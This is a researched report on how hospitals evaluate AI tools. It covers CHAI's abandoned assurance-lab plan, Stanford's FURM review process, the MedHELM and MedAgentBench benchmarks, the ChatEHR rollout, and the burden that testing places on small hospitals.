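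Hospitals would still have had to do their own tests under the plan. CHAI said in *Building Trust in Health AI* that the laboratories would complement local validation and monitoring. By November 2024, Shah was describing them as a first stage. Jain, Shah and their colleagues wrote that the laboratories could gradually give way to shared software that hospitals ran themselves, and that only the hospital could evaluate how a tool fitted into its workflow.

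### Supporters and critics

The plan had supporters in government from the start, including two of Shah's co-authors, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, then the national coordinator for health information technology. Both joined CHAI's board as non-voting members when it relaunched as a non-profit in March 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that a hospital has to validate AI in the setting where it will use it, and told a conference that he knew of no American health system that could do so. That September, deputy health secretary Andrea Palm announced that the Biden administration would launch a national network of laboratories. Anderson said at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant.

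CHAI's founding health systems, including Stanford, Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Johns Hopkins, pledged it $1.25 million, though it is unclear whether that was the amount from each or the total. Stanford University's undated profile, *Nigam Shah*, lists him as a member of CHAI's board of directors.

In June 2024, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA to ask about its part in the laboratories and how the laboratories' role differed from its own authority to approve medical devices. They supported the agency's aims but warned it against handing over its responsibilities to a group that did not guarantee small businesses a say. The involvement of Google and Microsoft concerned them most. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in health care start-ups, argued that big technology companies would gain control over which AI products reached the market. Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board in July.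 Tripathi said he was leaving because he had a new post, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

a16z was not a neutral critic, because the start-ups it invests in would have had to go through these tests, but its concern was reasonable. A testing fee is a bigger burden for a start-up than for Microsoft, and a company that helps to design a test can steer it towards its own strengths. Shah had warned on the NEJM AI podcast about depending on two large technology companies, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, sat on CHAI's board. But without an independent report, a start-up has to persuade each hospital separately, which is easier for a company with a famous name.

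The tests were voluntary, and CHAI could not keep a product off the market. But in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the health department published a plan that cited the JAMA article and raised the possibility of new rules to encourage this kind of testing. It was therefore reasonable to fear that a private group might become a regulator.

The plan also had practical problems. Academic medical centres such as Stanford develop AI themselves, so a company that sent a model to a laboratory there might be giving its secrets to a competitor. Nobody had settled who would pay. If developers paid, the laboratories would have a reason to please them, and if hospitals paid, the poorest could not afford testing. When about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they were still asking who the customers would be, who would fund the tests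 and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Around that time, Anderson told reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

### Why CHAI gave up the plan

The plan collapsed in early 2025, near the start of Donald Trump's second term. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that there was no single cause, but recalled that one of the best-resourced hospitals in the country was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models it already used, and could not afford to do the same for many more. He said doctors and nurses cared about "the post-deployment monitoring", whereas CHAI had assumed they would be most interested in testing before a purchase.

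This explains only part of what happened, since Shah and his co-authors had included monitoring in their proposal, and CHAI could have kept the laboratories and given them more of that work. But an outside laboratory is badly placed to do it. Checking whether a model is getting worse requires repeatedly comparing its predictions with what happens to the hospital's patients, and the hospital has those records. The questions about money were also still open. The hospital's complaint supports what Shah said at the symposium, because even a rich institution was struggling to pay for careful work on a few models.

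CHAI did certify one testing partnership, in May 2025. The company BeeKeeperAI would test heart failure models from different vendors on patient data from the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools removed identifying details from the data, and the models ran on it inside a secure system, which should have eased the worry about trade secrets. But the partnership could not provide local validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. A hospital would learn whether a model worked on a nationally representative set of patients, but would still have to find out whether it worked on the hospital's own patients.

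CHAI was slow to tell people about the change. On 3 June 2025, Anderson told a members' meeting at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead". That month CHAI presented four more companies as "assurance resource providers", and Anderson called the shift a matter of "naming conventions". But the role had changed much more than the name, because these companies sell hospitals software and services for managing the AI they already have, whereas a laboratory was supposed to judge products independently. Anderson has since called the laboratories a misstep. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI said it had brought together a large and motivated coalition but had "thus far failed to deliver".

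The fiercest attack on CHAI came months after it had dropped its plan for the laboratories, a decision to which the loss of the Biden administration's support may have contributed. In October 2025, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary wrote in the Washington Examiner that CHAI was trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body and that its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial guidance. They said they would not force taxpayers to fund assurance laboratories. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left the group, and Horvitz left its board.

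Anderson replied that people mistake CHAI's interest in transparency for a wish to be a gatekeeper. He said that the government had requested CHAI's meetings with the Trump administration, and that no health care provider had left after the article, while several had joined. Mara Lederman, co-founder of Signal1, one of the four companies, suggested thinking of CHAI as a start-up, which might normally change how it describes itself every three months. That defence works better for a product than for a safety standard, because hospitals can rely on a standard only if it stays the same for a while.

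### Shah at Stanford Health AI Week

Shah was still making the case for CHAI in the weeks when the plan was failing. On 18 February 2025 he gave an online PHUSE talk, *Responsible AI in a Healthcare System*. According to its abstract, the talk would end with the "rationale and vision" for collaborations such as CHAI.

That June, RAISE Health's symposium became part of Stanford Health AI Week, which had six events. One was CHAI's leadership summit. *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts* (Armitage, 2025) reports that Shah gave the closing remarks at another, a symposium on AI in medical imaging. He worried that the field was falling into the "Turing Trap", the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's phrase for building AI that merely duplicates what people already do. Shah called this "a very replacement mindset" and hoped to see more work that a person could never imagine doing without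 a machine. This fits his complaint that hospitals buy efficiency and get no extra care for it.

Other speakers that week described gaps the laboratories might have helped fill. The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo said that only 5% of health AI studies use real patient data, and that 95% of evaluations measure accuracy while 16% assess bias or fairness.

Armitage does not quote Shah on the laboratories. The HLTH Forward Podcast host's summary of a later interview with Shah covers incentives and Stanford's own tools but does not mention the laboratories. Stanford held the week again in June 2026, with eight symposia (Stanford University, 2026). The programme for Stanford University's *RAISE Health Symposium* listed Robert Wachter and Nate Gross, OpenAI's vice-president of health.

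### Smaller successors

Hospitals still need help with testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, 61% check their accuracy locally and 44% check for bias. Well-resourced health systems run these checks more often than rural hospitals and those serving poor areas. Sanford Health, which has 48 medical centres in the Midwest, tests new AI products before it deploys them. But its chief medical officer for virtual care, David Newman, told Axios that the work takes enormous resources and that smaller systems could hardly keep it up. The day before, he had found 22 emails from AI companies in his inbox.

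The American Heart Association is building the closest equivalent to one of Shah's proposed laboratories. Its AI Assessment Lab, a partnership with the company Dandelion Health, will validate models that predict heart disease and related conditions. Limiting the lab to one field makes the job more manageable, because the same patient data can be used to test many competing products. However, the lab won't help hospitals check billing tools or sepsis models.

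Other organisations now sell or grant certificates for health AI, including the Consumer Technology Association and URAC, which accredits health care organisations. CHAI has partnered with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. All of this is voluntary. In *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*, Duff-Brown (2026) summarises an interview with the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello and writes that "voluntary means uneven".

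The Health AI Partnership, another group of health care organisations, is trying to teach small providers to do the testing themselves. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (2025) describes its work since 2024 with four community health centres and one community hospital. Each site chose a tool, such as software that writes up a doctor's notes, and gets advice from experts at larger institutions on how to evaluate and run it. This approach addresses local testing, which the BeeKeeperAI partnership could not do, but it covers only five sites and its money comes from philanthropy.

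Shah's original idea also has supporters abroad. *Misaligned by design* (2026) adapts the American proposal for the Nordic countries, where regional centres would audit data, test AI tools for invented facts and monitor them in use. The centres would belong to existing bodies such as the national medicines agencies, and primary care researchers would supply the cases. This would avoid O'Neill and Makary's main objection to CHAI, that a private group was taking on a regulator's work without being accountable to the public.

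## How a hospital tests its own AI, in talks and podcasts of 2025 and 2026

By April 2025 the plan for national laboratories was collapsing, and hospitals still had to find out whether their AI worked. On 8 April Shah spoke to a summit of executives about usable records of what happened to a hospital's patients, which the hospital needs before it can test any model. Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science and Accenture's *AI Frontiers in Healthcare and Medicine Executive Summit* (2025) summarises the talk.

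Shah asked the audience to picture one patient's history as a timeline. Each event leaves different data, such as a diagnosis code, a doctor's note, a lab result or a scan. The data sit in many IT systems, so somebody has to combine them. Even then the timeline is mostly gaps, because nobody has a scan at every visit. Shah thought people should treat the gaps as information, since a missing measurement can mean the patient didn't need it.

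A missing test result can also mean the patient had the test at another hospital or couldn't get an appointment. A model that learns from missing results is partly learning the hospital's testing practices. If the hospital starts giving everyone the test, the model's predictions may get worse even though the patients are no different.

Joining up the data is expensive, and Shah said hospitals have to justify the cost by showing what the timelines add to science, medical practice and the delivery of care. One model will rarely justify it. Suppose the timelines cost $3 million a year to maintain and a typical model saves $500,000 a year. A hospital would lose $2.5 million a year with one model but gain $2 million with ten that use the same timelines.

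One ambitious use is to train a model on many patient timelines so that it can continue a new one, with diagnoses, procedures, drugs and lab values in a plausible order. Shah and colleagues assessed such models in a Nature Medicine commentary in January 2026. They judged the models to be roughly at the stage ChatGPT's predecessors had reached between GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’*. A hospital could generate 100 possible futures for a patient and count how many include a return to hospital, but it could use that count as a probability only after checking such counts against what happened to real patients.

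### How Stanford decides what to deploy

Stanford Health Care requires an assessment called FURM for every AI system proposed for deployment. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), which has Shah as last author, gives the name as "fair, useful and reliable AI models". In the summit booklet, the M stands for monetary sustainability, which the assessment also covers.

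One of their examples is a model for peripheral arterial disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow, usually to the legs. The model gives each patient a risk score, which the hospital uses to choose which patients to refer to its vascular medicine clinic. A doctor, researcher or company that wants to use a model like this brings it to Shah's data science team. A team member coordinates the assessment, and clinicians, IT staff, financial analysts and ethicists each do part of it.

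The assessment has three stages. In the first, the team decides whether the idea is worth pursuing, which it can do before the model exists. It diagrams the workflow, marking each point where a person or software acts on the model's score, and looks for alternatives to the model. For arterial disease, an obvious alternative is for a doctor to compare the blood pressure at the ankle with the pressure in the arm. The model is worth having only if it finds patients whom doctors would otherwise miss.

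The team then simulates the workflow with a tool called APLUS, much as it simulated 500 hospital days for advance care planning. The team enters the model's accuracy, the staff and appointments available, and the value of each possible result. The measure of value depends on the model's purpose, so for a model meant to reduce readmissions, it might be the days patients spend in hospital over the next six months. For one that looks for heart attacks in the emergency department, it would be how long patients wait.

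Financial analysts compare the cost of the new workflow with that of the current one, counting the software, its upkeep, the staff who act on it and the care that follows. For each referral for arterial disease, an insurer or patient pays the clinic for a visit and perhaps for scans and surgery. A model could therefore be financially sustainable for Stanford and still raise total health spending, which worried Jain and colleagues.

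For the ethical review, staff interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and look for differences in what they want. The staff ask who is responsible for the model's performance, whether anyone can switch it off, and what to tell patients. For instance, a patient might want to know about a high risk score immediately, while the clinic would rather wait until it can offer an appointment.

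In stage two, the team plans a test on Stanford's own past records and works out where the software will run and what data it needs. Sometimes the team finds that the hospital lacks the infrastructure to run the model. In stage three, the team plans how to monitor the model and designs an experiment to measure whether the workflow does any good after launch.

Of the first six systems that Callahan and colleagues assessed, two moved on to planning and implementation. Stanford therefore doesn't approve everything, but this doesn't show whether it picked the right two, since the other four were never put into use. When the team advises against going ahead, it explains what changes might alter its recommendation.

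Such a process needs support from the hospital's leaders, because it will disappoint doctors and vendors. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, David Entwistle, Stanford Health Care's chief executive, advised other hospitals not to be "excited by all the glitz and glamour". Stanford has also assessed a risk model for cancer patients and a model that checks chest scans for signs that a person might benefit from a statin, according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*.

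### MedHELM

FURM works best for a model that does one task. A language model can answer almost any question about any patient, so there is no single workflow to simulate. Shah's group and its partners built MedHELM to find out which medical tasks language models do well.

They first listed the tasks that people in medicine do and grouped them with help from clinicians. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties checked the groupings. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 groups, under five headings: clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, research, and administration.

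Each test has some material, an instruction and a scoring rule. A model might have to calculate a bleeding risk score from a patient's notes. If the right answer is 4, a computer can mark the response by checking for an exact match. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* explains that other tasks are open-ended. Two good summaries of the same record may share few sentences, so matching words is a poor way to mark them.

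For open-ended tasks, the researchers used a jury of three language models, which rated each response for accuracy, completeness and clarity. They compared the jury's ratings with clinicians' ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The jury was therefore about as good a substitute for a clinician as another clinician would be, but that is a low standard because the clinicians agreed so little. Some of the jurors also came from the same model families as the models being tested, which might have biased their ratings in those models' favour.

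The first version, in May 2025, tested nine models on 35 sets of questions. DeepSeek R1 came first, winning about two-thirds of its head-to-head comparisons, and OpenAI's o3-mini was close behind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well for less money. Companies have since replaced all nine models with much stronger ones, so the ranking is out of date.

The differences between tasks may last longer. Most models scored around 0.75 to 0.85 out of 1 for writing notes, but only 0.53 to 0.63 for administration, where hospitals have been keenest to use AI. Part of that gap may come from the marking, because a jury can give a mediocre note partial credit, while an administrative question with one right answer is marked right or wrong.

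### What the scores leave out

In October 2026, Stanford University published *Measuring What Medical AI Can Actually Do*, in which Shah and his colleague Jonathan Chen look back on three years of building increasingly hard and realistic benchmarks. Chen had earlier led the work on MedAgentBench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks in addition to answering questions. "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things," he said in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*.

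MedAgentBench puts a model inside a simulated electronic health record and gives it 300 tasks written by physicians, such as finding a result, ordering a test or prescribing a drug. In the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 70% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 64%. Those models are old now, but the test is still a better guide to hospital work than an exam, because an agent can know the right dose and enter it in the wrong place.

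An agent can also reach the right answer through a bad process. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks should cover the agent's clinical reasoning, the safety of its process and its use of resources. If a benchmark scores only the final answer, an agent that orders five needless blood tests before the right scan gets full marks.

A hospital could not work out from even a perfect benchmark how many patients a model would help. Suppose doctors working alone make the right decision for 900 of 1,000 patients, and a model makes it for 950, correcting 80 of the doctors' mistakes but getting 30 other cases wrong that the doctors had right. If doctors consult the model about half of their patients and take its advice half the time when it disagrees with them, 20 patients get a better decision and seven or eight get a worse one. The net gain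 is about 12 patients, not 50. Some of those 12 would have recovered anyway, or have a disease that no treatment can help.

To measure the benefit, the hospital has to compare patients whose doctors had the tool with similar patients whose doctors didn't. That takes much longer than running a benchmark.

### The pilot with Atropos Health

Shah distinguished between these two kinds of testing on the Becker's Health IT podcast in 2025. He was there to discuss a pilot that would combine two AI products during a patient's visit, and said the people running it would have to answer two questions: how to evaluate the combination, and "How do you know it's adding value?"

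The pilot grew out of a problem Shah has worked on since about 2011. He said that physicians who tracked their own decisions often found relevant published evidence for under 5% of them. A hospital can instead study what happened to similar patients in its records, but that usually takes six months or more. Stanford's "green button" project cut the time to two days. "We spun out Atropos Health," Shah said, and the company cut it to three or four hours. Its newer product, ChatRWD, mostly automates the process and can answer many questions in under five minutes.

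In the pilot, Microsoft's software would transcribe the visit. The system would extract a question from the transcript, search the medical literature and query Atropos for what had happened to similar patients. The doctor would see up to two links in the draft note and could open them with the patient there. Shah expected the first doctors, in community practices around the San Francisco Bay, to have the system before the end of 2025.

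If the transcript, the extracted question, the choice of similar patients and the analysis are each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. Choosing the best component for each step doesn't guarantee the best system either. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which the summit booklet lists among Shah's papers, tested teams of AI agents on 2,400 real cases of abdominal disease. The team built from the best agent for each step got 68% of diagnoses right, while another team got 77%.

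A quick analysis of patient records can also mislead, because doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, which can make a good drug seem harmful. Researchers with months to spend can look for such distortions. Shah said the system declines to answer when there are too few similar patients or the condition is poorly defined, but those safeguards don't address this problem.

Showing that the pilot adds value would be harder still. If doctors open a link in 10% of visits and change the treatment in 10% of those, the pilot changes treatment in only 1% of visits. A trial would need very many patients to detect any effect on their health. The hospital could more easily count how often doctors open the links and have specialists judge whether the changes in treatment were sensible.

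Shah has a conflict of interest here. He co-founded Atropos, Stanford had already bought its product, and he leads AI and data science at the hospital. Stanford requires faculty to disclose outside financial interests related to their work and can attach conditions to those interests. Disclosure wouldn't resolve this conflict, since Shah's own team coordinates the FURM assessments. The results would be more convincing if people who neither report to him nor hold a stake in Atropos decided how to measure the pilot's success.

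### ChatEHR in daily use

ChatEHR, which lets Stanford's clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in plain language, has grown well beyond a pilot. The host of the HLTH Forward Podcast wrote in 2026 that about 3,000 physicians use it each day.

Shah and his colleagues described its early results in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026). In the first three months after launch, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions, or fewer than two per user a week. The host's figure of 3,000 physicians using it daily would be a very large increase, unless it counts everyone who has access. The team also built seven automations for fixed jobs, such as checking whether a patient qualifies for a transfer or looking for infections after surgery.

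Users asked for summaries more than anything else. The team estimated that each summary contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations (invented statements) and 1.6 inaccuracies. Those averages don't separate errors that could hurt a patient, such as a missing allergy, from errors that are usually harmless, such as a wrong date for an old operation. The team also found that benchmarks were not enough for monitoring free-form use, because clinicians ask whatever they like and nobody has written the right answers in advance.

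The team estimated that ChatEHR saved $6 million in its first year. Its framework for valuing the tool covered lower costs, saved time and extra revenue, but Shah's own arguments give reason to treat these differently. Saved time is only an efficiency gain until someone uses it to care for more patients. Extra revenue benefits Stanford, but insurers and patients pay it. Only the lower costs clearly make care cheaper to provide, and only if the savings exceed what the hospital spends on running ChatEHR.

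On the HLTH Forward Podcast, Shah complained about AI that serves billing and prior authorisation, and warned that better technology won't make up for bad incentives. Michelle Mello similarly says that early adoption is concentrated in billing tools and in software that transcribes visits, according to Duff-Brown. Transcription also helps doctors, though Shah told Becker's that it could automate billing paperwork too.

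A federal survey only partly supports him. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025) found that billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI in hospitals, but the most common use was predicting which inpatients would get sicker. The survey counted how many hospitals used AI for each purpose, not how many patients they used it on, and a hospital may use its billing software on every patient and its risk model on a few.

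### Hospitals without Stanford's staff

Callahan and colleagues offer other hospitals their templates and open-source tools, and say that the methods are feasible elsewhere. But a small hospital may have nobody to use them, since it is unlikely to employ a data scientist or an ethicist. In *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, Wells, Nguyen and McWilliams (2025) say that existing frameworks often lack practical guidance for health systems, and they propose their own.

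In the federal survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those, about four in five said they had evaluated it for accuracy and about three in four for bias. These shares are higher than the 61% and 44% in the earlier study of 2,425 hospitals, but the figures may not be comparable, and a hospital that answers yes might have done anything from a full trial to a quick look at a vendor's report. Hospitals that belong to a larger system were more than twice as likely as independent ones to use predictive AI, so many of the hospitals least able to test it are not yet using it.

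Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than the hours of work. Stanford's fairness and reliability audit took 115 hours for two models. At that rate, checking 30 models once a year would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job. A medium-sized hospital could pay for that, but it would have to find someone able to do the work, and that person would need help from doctors and IT staff. Rural hospitals facing cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, may not be able to afford even one more salary.

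Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model precisely, a problem that money can't solve. Suppose a rural hospital treats 40 people for sepsis in a year and its warning model catches 30 of them. The model's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. If the rate fell by ten points the following year, the hospital probably couldn't tell the decline from chance. It would have to pool its results with similar hospitals that use the same model and count cases the same way.
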